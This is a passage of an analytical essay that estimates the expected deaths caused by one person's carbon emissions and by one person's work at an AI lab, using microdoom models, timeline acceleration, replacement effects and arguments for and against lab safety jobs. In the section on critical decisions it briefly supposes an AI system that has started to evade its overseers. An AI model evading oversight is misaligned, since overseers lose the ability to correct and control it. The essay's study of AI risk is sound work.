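Bressler's main 2025 estimate would give about 120,000 deaths worldwide for the same emissions, roughly 2,400 of them in Europe. His total counts deaths through the year 2300 and subtracts the cold deaths that warming prevents, so the two European figures don't measure quite the same thing. A fivefold gap is not alarming for estimates of this kind. The comparison doesn't check the other 98% of the deaths, which are outside Europe.

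Bressler appears not to have published a newer figure. His doctoral thesis, *Life, Death, and Pigouvian Taxes*, which Columbia University published in July 2025, repeats the main findings of the January paper. Other researchers have since applied the method to companies. In *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*, Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025) modeled the world with and without the emissions cuts that 3,084 companies had pledged. They found that over 92% of the companies could each save at least one life by 2100 by keeping their pledges, and that all 3,084 together could save over 4.4 million.

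Some of these companies emit only 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year and would prevent about a hundred-millionth of a degree of warming, too little for any thermometer to detect. The result does not independently support Bressler, because Baldassare and colleagues used a global version of the same country curves. They also assumed that temperature will affect mortality through 2100 as it has in the past, which they think is unlikely.

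In *How much harm does each of us do?*, John Broome (2021) measured the harm in years of life instead of deaths. He estimated that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if the response is moderately strong. He calls the estimate very tentative.

Counting the years of life lost as well as the deaths is useful, because a death count treats someone who dies a month early the same as someone who loses 50 years. Broome's figures depend far more than Bressler's on what everyone else does. Moving from a very weak response to a moderately strong one cuts Broome's estimate by a factor of 12 or more, whereas in Bressler's 2021 model, holding warming to 2.4 °C instead of 4.1 °C only halves the harm. The comparison is rough because the scenarios may not match. But on either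 estimate, an American cannot work out the harm of emitting a tonne without forecasting other people's emissions.

### Kawall's diluted poison

Jason Kawall objected to Nolt's conclusion the year it appeared. He imagines an evil genius who makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing that dose among two billion people. The first option kills someone, while the second presumably harms nobody. Yet if one two-billionth of a lethal dose counted as one two-billionth of a death, the two options would be equally bad. Kawall concludes that Nolt was too quick to treat responsibility for a two-billionth of two billion deaths as responsibility for one death.

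Kawall is right that fractions of a dose do not add up to a death in this way. But his example has only one poisoner, and nobody dies, so there is no total harm to divide. He admits in a footnote that the analogy is imperfect. Billions of other people are also emitting, he notes, and we know, or should know, that the combined result could be devastating.

In a closer analogy, two billion poisoners each spread one dose evenly over the same two billion people, so every victim receives one full dose. Let f be the probability density of the dose needed to kill a victim, as it was of the vote share in an election. If one poisoner stops, each victim's dose falls by one two-billionth, which saves that victim with a probability of about f(1) divided by two billion. Across two billion victims, the expected number of lives saved is about f(1).

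This number can be quite different from a share of the total:

- If half a dose is enough to kill anybody, all two billion victims die. Each poisoner's share of the total is one death, but f(1) is zero, because one poisoner's stopping would save nobody.
- If the lethal dose varies evenly between half a dose and one and a half doses, half of the victims die. Each poisoner's share is half a death, but f(1) is 1, so each poisoner who stops saves one life in expectation.
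- If there is only one poisoner, as in Kawall's example, the relevant density is f near zero, where the poison is harmless. The expected number of deaths is zero.

Bressler's method in effect finds f(1). It takes the slope of the damage curve at the temperatures the world is likely to reach, given everyone else's emissions. It would correctly give zero for the lone poisoner. Kawall's objection therefore applies to Nolt's division but not to Bressler's estimate.

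The Point gives the standard figure of about 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an average American's lifetime emissions warm the planet by about 0.6 billionths of a degree. Nobody has measured how many people such a small change kills, so Bressler has to assume that the curve relating deaths to warming stays smooth at that scale. Chappell's argument about the drop of engine oil also applies to warming: if a whole degree kills millions of people, the billionths of a degree that make it up cannot all be harmless. With billions of people exposed to heat over many decades, one also has little reason to think that one's own emissions fall in a range where extra warming kills nobody. Someone with no special information can therefore sensibly estimate the harm from the average number of deaths per degree.

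A more serious difficulty is that Bressler's figure applies to a tonne that enters the atmosphere. If I leave a liter of gasoline in the pump and somebody else burns it, I have saved nobody. Budolfson's *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility* defends the idea that people are not required to do what they know to be both costly and futile, and argues against Broome's view of climate ethics, among others. Judging whether cutting one's emissions is futile requires a separate estimate of how much one person's restraint reduces the world's emissions, which the mortality cost of carbon does not provide.

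Kawall also worries about the burden on people who cut their emissions. A 50-year-old American who tried to eliminate nearly all of hers might lose her job and healthcare, since nearly all jobs depend on fossil fuels at least indirectly. She could suffer as much as the people she was trying to protect. He recommends significant cuts by most people, together with political action, over radical cuts by a few. That seems sensible as a response to the harm, but it doesn't change the estimate of the harm's size.

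### Comparing emissions with AI work

Both kinds of estimate depend on the slope, not the total. Suppose someone put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and divided it equally among 100,000 contributors. Each would get one in a million, the same as in the running example. But this would be Nolt's method, which gives a share of the total. The figure of 8,300 expected deaths depends on how much one contributor changes the risk, which could be much more or less than an equal share, as it was for each poisoner.

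If one accepts a risk shift of one in a million, the AI contributor's expected harm is 8,300 deaths, far greater than an individual emitter's. At Bressler's main 2025 rate, causing that many deaths would take about 61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 47,500 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. A contributor would need to raise the chance of extinction by only one in 47 billion to match the expected deaths from one American's lifetime emissions.

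The climate number deserves more confidence than the AI number, though. Climate deaths are many separate events, so researchers can compare death rates on hot and cold days, in rich and poor places, over decades. The Climate Impact Lab, whose work is one of the three sources for Bressler's 2021 curve, drew on data covering 399 million deaths. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no record from which to draw a damage curve. Any estimate of how much a little more AI research changes the chance of extinction has to rest on judgment or on a model that nobody can test against past cases.

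Carbon dioxide is also much easier to count than AI work. A tonne emitted in Texas warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in India, so Bressler can apply one figure to everyone's emissions. AI research has no such unit. A year spent making models more capable and a year spent finding their flaws may have opposite effects, and two engineers with the same job title may differ greatly in how easily an employer could replace them.

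If the model is right and a million average Americans each cause 0.17 deaths in expectation, about 170,000 people will die as a result. We can't make a similar prediction from the average expected harm per AI contributor, however many contributors there are, because extinction either happens or it doesn't.

Climate researchers have data and a common unit, yet one researcher's central estimates range from 2,542 to 9,318 tonnes of emissions per death, and his low estimate in 2021 implied that emissions would reduce deaths on net. An estimate of how much an AI contributor changes the risk lacks both the data and the common unit, so it could easily be wrong by several factors of ten.

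## How much one AI researcher changes the chance of catastrophe

A figure like one in a million for an AI researcher has to be estimated from assumptions, because there are no data comparable to election results or death rates. One can divide the total risk among the people who contribute to it, estimate how much sooner dangerous AI arrives because of one person's work, or estimate the chance that one person will be present at a critical decision. The first method starts from the overall risk, which also limits the answers from the other two.

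### Estimates of the overall risk

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, soon supported Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Hinton told CNN that anybody who puts a number on the chance of AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The other guesses in the article range from 99.99%, given by AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

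Surveys and forecasting tournaments cover more people, but their answers differ almost as widely:

| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues | Fall 2023 | AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction | 5% |
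| 80 domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Published 2023 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) in the same tournament | Published 2023 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

Most people at the summit had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to, so a high median is unsurprising. The published results also leave out attendees who did not agree to share their answers. Several who did share thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction, and one put the chance of extinction below 10%. A similar selection effect applies to Hubinger, because people who think AI is harmless seldom lead AI safety teams.

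The researchers surveyed in 2023 are a broader group. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But they answered three years ago, before AI systems did much AI research. The superforecasters have the best record on ordinary questions, though nobody can check whether that skill carries over to an event that has never happened.

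In the tournament, the lowest 5% of forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI below about one in a million, and the highest 5% put it above 37%. One contributor cannot add more risk than the total, so someone in the lowest group has to reject the running example, in which a single person's work adds one in a million.

### Dividing the risk among the workforce

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Dividing a 10% risk equally among them gives each a share of 19 in a million, or about 157,000 expected deaths. That is too much, because it assigns none of the risk to other companies. Counting more people makes each share smaller, but the method has no rule for whether to include chip designers, investors and recruiters.

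Like John Nolt's climate estimate, the method gives a share of the total, not what one person adds. Estimating what one person adds requires a curve that relates the risk to the number of workers. People have drawn such curves mainly for AI safety researchers, whose work is meant to lower the risk. The effect of that work is measured in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects).

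An early model of this kind started with 350 safety workers and an ideal workforce of 100,000. It assumed that the ideal workforce would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with having no safety workers at all, and that returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the workforce achieves about as much as the last. This formula reproduces its result:

risk reduction with W workers = 20 points × ln(1 + W) / ln(1 + 100,000)

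Going from 350 workers to 351 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 49 microdooms, or 49 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the added worker's career saves about 407,000 lives in expectation.

A second version assumed that workers differ in productivity. The 350 workers together lower the risk by ten percentage points, with 10% of them responsible for 90% of the effect. A worker at the 10th percentile then averts 14 microdooms, one at the 50th averts 31, and one at the 90th averts 269. The mean is 286, higher than the 90th percentile, because a few people at the top avert so many. Someone who doesn't know where they will fall in this distribution should expect the mean. An experienced researcher who knows that their output is typical should use a figure closer to 31.

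The second version still divides up a total, so it measures the average researcher's effect rather than the effect of adding one more. If returns diminish, 500 researchers have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 have, and an extra researcher adds less than the average. Under the logarithmic formula, the first 350 workers reduce the risk by a combined 10.2 points, an average of 291 microdooms each, but the next worker reduces it by only 49 microdooms. Dividing the total therefore overstates the effect of one more career by a factor of six, even if every other assumption is right.

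The workforce has also grown. A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people working on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical roles. Putting 1,100 into the same formula lowers the estimated effect of one more career from 49 microdooms to 16.

A newer model, from 2026, gives a far lower estimate of a researcher's effect. It starts with a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of that risk. A student who graduates in 2029 would have 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives, equivalent to only 1.7 years of an average researcher's output, in a field whose total is about 15,000 researcher-years. The model also assumes that 70% of the student's contribution would have happened anyway. Together, these inputs give about 0.02 microdooms, or an expected 150 lives saved among people now alive.

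The two models differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Much of the gap comes from the overall risk, which is above 20% in the early model. The rest comes from the student's short career, replacement, and how much safety research helps. Nobody has measured that last effect, and the figure of 5% per doubling began as a suggestion in an online discussion. The models are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but I would not trust either answer to within a factor of 100.

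### Moving the date of dangerous AI

People who make AI more capable could add to the risk by bringing dangerous systems forward, which would leave less time for safety research and regulation. Leaving aside the benefits of earlier AI, the calculation is:

risk shift = added risk per year of earlier arrival × years by which one person brings arrival forward

Suppose that advanced AI arriving a year earlier adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, spread evenly over the hours of that year. A year has 8,760 hours, so arriving one hour earlier adds 0.01 / 8,760, or about 1.1 in a million. Multiplied by 8.3 billion people, that is about 9,500 expected deaths. To add a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the contributor in the running example would need to bring the date forward by 53 minutes.

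Even if some hours are more dangerous than others, at least one must add at least 1.1 in a million to the chance of catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to Chappell's example of molecules of engine oil.

Because the inputs multiply, changing any one of them tenfold changes the answer tenfold:

| Input | Value that gives 950 deaths | Value that gives 9,500 deaths | Value that gives 95,000 deaths |
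|---|---|---|---|
| Added risk per year of earlier arrival | 0.1 points | 1 point | 10 points |
| Time by which one person brings AI forward | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| People killed by the catastrophe | 830 million | 8.3 billion | more than are alive |

If the first two inputs are both wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the answer is either 95 or 950,000 deaths.

Someone that uncertain should not just use the middle figure either. Suppose the three values in the table for each of the first two inputs are equally likely, and the inputs are independent. The average of 0.1, 1 and 10 is 3.7, so the expected number of deaths is 3.7 × 3.7 × 9,500, or about 130,000. Most of that total comes from the one case in which both inputs take their highest values, which are the hardest guesses to defend.

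The assumption that each year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point is consistent with a total risk of 10%. A ten-year delay could then remove the risk entirely, if each year of preparation helped equally. A superforecaster who puts the total risk at 0.38% cannot accept this assumption, because a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. Some delays might not reduce the risk at all, if safety researchers can learn little until they have more advanced systems to study.

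### Where an hour could come from

The evidence on how fast AI research is moving is better than the evidence on how dangerous that speed is. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

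The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes models from other labs. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted a majority of the supporting evidence that the assessors found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace implies about labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

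1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, their rate of improvement has to rise by a factor of two to three to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. In a simple model in which the two matter equally, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to rise by a factor of four to nine.
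3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months, the increase in labor needed to keep up the pace is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff, reporting informally on themselves, put the effect of their internal models at about twelvefold.

If ten times the labor doubles the pace, the pace rises roughly with labor to the power of 0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. A 1% change in labor therefore changes the pace by about 0.3%. If dangerous AI is four years away and 10,000 equally productive researchers are working toward it, removing one of them for the whole period cuts labor by 0.01% and the pace by 0.003%. Over four years, or about 35,000 hours, that delays its arrival by just over an hour.

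An hour is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for one full-time researcher, before accounting for replacement. The number of researchers and the remaining time are assumptions, and a field of 100,000 would reduce the estimate to six minutes. The rule may also exaggerate the effect of one more person. Cotra compares the help from AI to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people. Ten people working for one day have to divide the work and wait for one another, unlike one person with ten days.

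The effect of an early contribution could also grow if slightly better AI sped up later research, or fade if using up an easy discovery made the next one slower to find. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so growth is more likely than fading in the near term.

### Being present at a critical decision

The date-shift method treats research as a smooth flow of work, but a few choices may matter far more than the rest. A lab might have to decide whether to release a model that failed a safety test, or whether to keep running a system that had started to evade its overseers. One person's effect through such a decision is:

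risk shift = chance that the decision arises × chance of being involved × net chance of tipping it toward danger × difference it makes to the risk of extinction

The third term is the chance of turning a safe decision into a dangerous one, minus the chance of the reverse. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of facing a decision that changes the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. An engineer might have a 1% chance of being involved, perhaps by running the test the decision depends on, and, if involved, a net 1% chance of making the decision dangerous. Multiplying these figures gives a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction, or 8,300 expected deaths.

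This method has the least evidence behind it, because no lab has yet faced a decision known to have such stakes. Its estimates depend heavily on the person's position. An executive who was certain to be involved and had a net 10% chance of tipping the decision toward danger would raise the risk by 1,000 in a million, or 8.3 million expected deaths.

A member of a small group can have a large chance of being decisive. If the other six members of a seven-person board each vote yes or no independently and with equal probability, the seventh has a 31% chance of casting the deciding vote. Real board members see the same evidence and influence one another, so the chance is lower if most of them already lean the same way, as it is for voters in a safe state.

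Formal control is also concentrated among a few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing as leaving its founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of shares. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes over running the company once enough founders have left. Axios reported that Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Someone with his views might be far more likely to tip a decision toward caution, and the same formula would then give a large number of expected lives saved.

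### What remains after replacement

An hour's difference assumes that nobody would do the researcher's work if they left. Usually a lab would hire someone else. If the replacement would do 90% as much, the difference shrinks to six minutes, and the expected deaths fall from 9,500 to 950. At 99%, they fall to 95. If the replacement would do better, the researcher is slowing the lab down by staying.

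When an AI lab fills a vacancy, the field as a whole may still be short a researcher. The new hire may have left another AI lab, which then has a vacancy of its own, and this continues until a job stays empty or someone joins from outside the field. AI research loses almost nothing if that newcomer would otherwise have designed video games, but it loses a whole researcher if every qualified person already works in AI, however quickly the first lab fills its vacancy.

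Anthropic's finances suggest that it is short of suitable people more than money. Its revenue over the year to September was more than $6.6 million per employee, according to EconoTimes, and it had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account of the filing. Anthropic can therefore afford to hire both the researcher and the next good candidate. If the researcher leaves, that candidate may not be a replacement, because Anthropic would have hired them anyway. This is a reason to count more of the hour as the researcher's own contribution, at least for people with scarce skills.

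In AI safety, too, a large number of applicants does not guarantee a supply of equally good researchers. Applications to MATS, a large training program for safety researchers, have been growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of people who go on to do research has been growing only 1.25-fold. The 2026 model of a student's career nonetheless assumed that only 30% of the student's contribution would not have happened otherwise, a figure its author described as a judgment call.

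AI systems are the newer kind of replacement, and their effect depends on whether they multiply human work or substitute for it. If AI makes each of 10,000 researchers ten times as productive, one researcher still does one ten-thousandth of the work, so losing that person slows progress by the same fraction as before. If AI instead does the work of 90,000 additional researchers, and would continue no matter who left, one researcher's share falls to one in 100,000, and the effect of losing that person shrinks from an hour to about six minutes.

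In Cotra's time warp, AI multiplies human researchers' output, which would leave them hard to replace for now, but that may not last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly all of that research is plausibly automated by the end of the year. An engineer's work would then hardly affect how soon AI advances, though people with authority over the systems could still affect what happens.

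Faster progress also shortens the one-hour delay, even if it replaces no researchers. If the pace doubled again, so that dangerous AI were two years away instead of four, removing one researcher in 10,000 would delay it by only half an hour. Each hour of delay might matter more, however, because it would be a larger share of the time left to prepare.

### An engineer, a researcher with a rare idea and an executive

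The effects of these considerations vary widely between contributors. In the next table, a year's earlier arrival is still assumed to add one percentage point of risk, and all the other values are invented but not absurd.

| Contributor | What they do | Risk shift without replacement | What happens without them | Risk shift after replacement | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineer | brings AI forward by an hour | 1.1 in a million | the next hire does 90% as much | 0.11 in a million | 950 |
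| Researcher with a rare idea | speeds up the field by 5% for four years | about 1,900 in a million | someone else has the idea six months later | 250 in a million | 2.1 million |
| Executive | has a net 10% chance of tipping a critical decision toward danger | 1,000 in a million | a successor has a net 9% chance | 100 in a million | 830,000 |

The engineer's expected harm depends mostly on the labor market. A specialist whom nobody can replace adds the full 9,500 expected deaths, while someone doing routine work that AI already does well may add almost none.

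The researcher's figure depends on how soon somebody else would have had the same idea. An idea that speeds up the field by 5% for six months saves about nine days of work. If a rival or an AI system would have found it in two weeks, it saves 17 hours, and the expected deaths fall from 2.1 million to about 160,000. Anthropic evidently believes some of what it knows would help competitors, since it described its redactions from METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This supports the view that ideas can matter a good deal, but it also suggests that a researcher can change the result as much by keeping an idea secret, or publishing it, as by discovering it.

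The executive's chance of being decisive is much larger than the engineer's, but most of it disappears if the likely successor would have made the same choice. The difference between a 10% and a 9% chance of changing the decision is a guess about two people's judgment under pressure. If the successor were more reckless, the executive's presence would lower the risk.

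## Whether one contributor raises or lowers the risk

Like the executive with a reckless successor, engineers and safety researchers may lower the risk by staying at a lab. The one-in-a-million shift in the running example could therefore be an increase or a decrease in risk.

Someone who doesn't know which way their work pushes has to subtract one estimate from another:

net risk shift = (chance of raising the risk × size of the increase) − (chance of lowering the risk × size of the decrease)

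Suppose a researcher has a 49% chance of raising the risk of extinction by ten microdooms and a 51% chance of lowering it by ten. The expected increase is 4.9 microdooms and the expected decrease is 5.1, so on balance the researcher lowers the risk by 0.2 microdooms. That saves about 1,700 expected lives, compared with 83,000 expected lives saved or lost when the risk changes by ten microdooms.

Small changes in the inputs reverse this result. If the two chances are swapped, the researcher causes 1,700 expected deaths instead. If the chances stay the same but the possible increase is eleven microdooms instead of ten, the researcher causes about 2,400. An error of a tenth is not unusual in estimates like these.

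### How one job can push both ways

Speeding up AI is the most direct way to raise the risk. By the one-hour calculation, a typical researcher whom nobody would replace adds about 1.1 microdooms.

Competition between labs may add to the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if the main safety problems take years or decades to solve, racing labs will find it very difficult to halt for long enough. People have to move slowly to notice and solve such problems, so a race leaves time only for the easiest ones. A contributor who helps one lab pull ahead may also push its rivals to hurry, and the one-hour calculation leaves out this effect.

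A respected researcher also lends a lab credibility. Remmelt Ellen calls this safety-washing in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. A lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell its products.

A contributor may also lower the risk. A safety researcher may find or fix a dangerous flaw, and someone inside a lab may persuade its leaders to delay a release. A careful person who takes a job also keeps a less careful one out of it. But if the careful person is more skilled, they also speed up AI, which adds risk. An engineer who is 10% more productive than the next candidate makes AI arrive another six minutes sooner, which adds 0.11 microdooms, so the engineer's extra care has to lower the risk by more than that.

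The next table adds up these effects for one safety researcher at a lab, first under optimistic assumptions and then under pessimistic ones. The 1.1 is the one-hour figure, and the 16 and 0.02 come from the two models of safety careers in the previous section. The other numbers are guesses.

| What the researcher does | Optimistic (microdooms) | Pessimistic (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI | +0.1 | +1.1 |
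| Adds to racing and lends the lab credibility | +0.1 | +5 |
| Makes AI safer through research | −16 | −0.02 |
| Influences decisions inside the lab | −1 | 0 |
| Keeps out a less careful worker | −1 | 0 |
| Net change in the risk | −17.8 | +6.1 |

The totals run from about 148,000 expected lives saved to about 50,000 expected deaths. The row for safety research matters most. Even with every other figure at its pessimistic value, a contributor whose research averted more than about six microdooms would lower the risk overall.

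### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years studying AI risk and related questions at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he explains why he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future, but he still thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance.

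Carlsmith judges that the good Anthropic can do outweighs what it adds to the AI race. His main reason is that AI companies can do some useful things better than anyone else, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can test safety methods on the most advanced models and share the results, show the public how models misbehave, and argue for regulation. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison should include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, and says he is "less sure than I'd like to be" about the whole judgment.

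Carlsmith does not think his decision depends on it, however. A new employee usually strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful lab should expect to do harm. But a particular job can reduce the risk. If a lab adds 1,000 microdooms to the risk and one of its safety researchers removes ten, the researcher is doing good at a harmful lab. Carlsmith says he knows people in this position, at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. This is his intuition about people whose work he knows, and outsiders can't easily check it.

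Carlsmith thinks that cures and economic growth do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has given much the same reason for taking part in the race. This reasoning keeps the labs in their prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would continue whatever Anthropic did, so the company should support a coordinated halt but need not shut down alone.

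One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and complained that Carlsmith ignored the option of opposing the labs, for example by working toward an international treaty. It is fair to compare the job with such alternatives. If Carlsmith could lower the risk by 15 microdooms through treaty work and by ten at Anthropic, taking the Anthropic job would leave the risk five microdooms higher than treaty work would, even though the job itself lowers it. He says much of his uncertainty is about what else he could be doing, but he chose not to explain his thinking about it.

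### The case against safety work at AI labs

Ellen thinks a technical safety researcher does harm, in expectation, by joining OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and Ellen believes no general safety method can catch up. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and research into dangerous capabilities may give other people ideas for building them. Commercial pressure may also force an employee hired for safety work to do something else.

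The careers organization 80,000 Hours disagreed in a reply under Ellen's post. It thinks a job at a lab, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. Its published advice included the argument that moving faster could keep less cautious projects from entering the field. Ellen replied that staff at three competing labs could all be making that argument about one another. If all three speed up, none gains a lead and advanced AI arrives sooner. The argument could still be true of the most careful lab, but a worker needs better evidence than the employer's own opinion that their lab is the most careful.

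Another commenter argued that if you turn down a lab job, someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take it. People in an organization influence one another's beliefs, so a lab full of people who expect AI to be safe will behave worse than one where some keep warning that it could kill everyone. The commenter thought this probably justified taking even jobs that make AI more capable. The argument for taking those jobs is strongest if the replacement would be just as productive but much less careful. If the replacement would also be less productive, turning down the job would slow the lab.

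There may also be a reason to help a lab that will probably fail. If the lab has a 20% chance of building superintelligence safely, a researcher who raised that to 20.01% would have achieved something remarkable for one person. That hundredth of a percentage point is 100 microdooms, or 830,000 expected lives. If each year of earlier arrival adds one percentage point of risk, the researcher could bring AI forward by more than three and a half days before the harm canceled the gain.

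But 100 microdooms is six times the estimate for one more safety researcher in a field of 1,100 people, and 5,000 times the lowest estimate. The reply is right about how much such a small improvement would be worth, but it doesn't show that a typical researcher can make one. It also assumes that the lab will build superintelligence whether or not the researcher joins. Suppose a slower effort by others would succeed 80% of the time. A researcher who raises this lab's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, but also makes it 0.017 points more likely to build superintelligence before the slower effort does, leaves the overall chance of success unchanged.

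### Could safety work make the disaster worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that successful safety work could itself be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to help her grip. Chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall from a greater height, and you should refuse to give her any. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

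1. A safety failure will certainly occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide safety measures. The argument does not apply to airplane checklists or sterile surgical instruments, because these don't make the next accident much more destructive. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

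Cappelen and colleagues argue that as AI grows more powerful, safety has to become almost perfect, while fallible people still write the rules and the code. This is their reply to optimists who reject the premise that a failure is certain. They compare the problem to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Causing damage doesn't take that much precision. Even if AI were as good at preventing harm as at causing it, the balance between the two would fluctuate, and one moment when prevention fell behind could be enough for a failure.

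However, the argument depends more on what people would do after a small disaster than on certainty. Suppose a failure that killed 10,000 people would lead governments to ban advanced AI for good. Preventing that failure would save lives on balance only if the chance of extinction afterward was below 1 in 830,000. If people would keep developing AI anyway, preventing the failure would save 10,000 lives without changing the later danger. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be larger. They agree that safety work is hard to assess if disaster is coming anyway, but add that AI that seems safe may attract more money and so bring the disaster sooner.

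A developer's attitude to risk can produce a similar result without any early failure. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. If a company launches as soon as the danger falls to 5%, better safety research makes it launch sooner but doesn't lower the danger at launch.

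Few companies are likely to follow such a rigid rule, but the example shows when safety work helps least. It does more good if the lab would launch on the same date anyway, or if the work reveals a danger that makes the lab wait. Cappelen and colleagues also allow for measures that limit the damage from a fall, such as handles fixed to the rock that the climber can grab on the way down. Their argument therefore applies less to a researcher who works on limiting the damage from a failing system than to one who mainly makes powerful models reliable enough to sell.

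### How many lives earlier AI could save

Earlier AI might also save lives. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 7,100 an hour. If advanced AI prevented all these deaths, developing it a year earlier would save 62 million people, or 0.75% of the 8.3 billion now alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's acceleration would therefore break even if it raised the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

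This greatly changes the one-hour calculation, in which a year's acceleration adds a full percentage point of risk. Each hour still causes 9,500 expected deaths, but it now prevents 7,100, for a net increase of 2,400. If a year added only half a point, each hour would cause about 4,700 expected deaths, and the researcher would prevent 2,400 more than they caused. The estimates of added risk in the previous section ranged from 0.1 to 10 points a year, so the break-even rate falls well inside the range of reasonable guesses.

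The break-even rate of 0.75 points rests on assumptions that favor acceleration. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the rate would be about 0.37 points. If there were a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, the cures would arrive only 90% of the time, and the rate would be about 0.67 points. A wait between building the AI and curing diseases makes little difference, because acceleration still brings the cures a year sooner. Counting future generations would lower the rate much further.

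Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about existential risk, did a fuller version of this calculation. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

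(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

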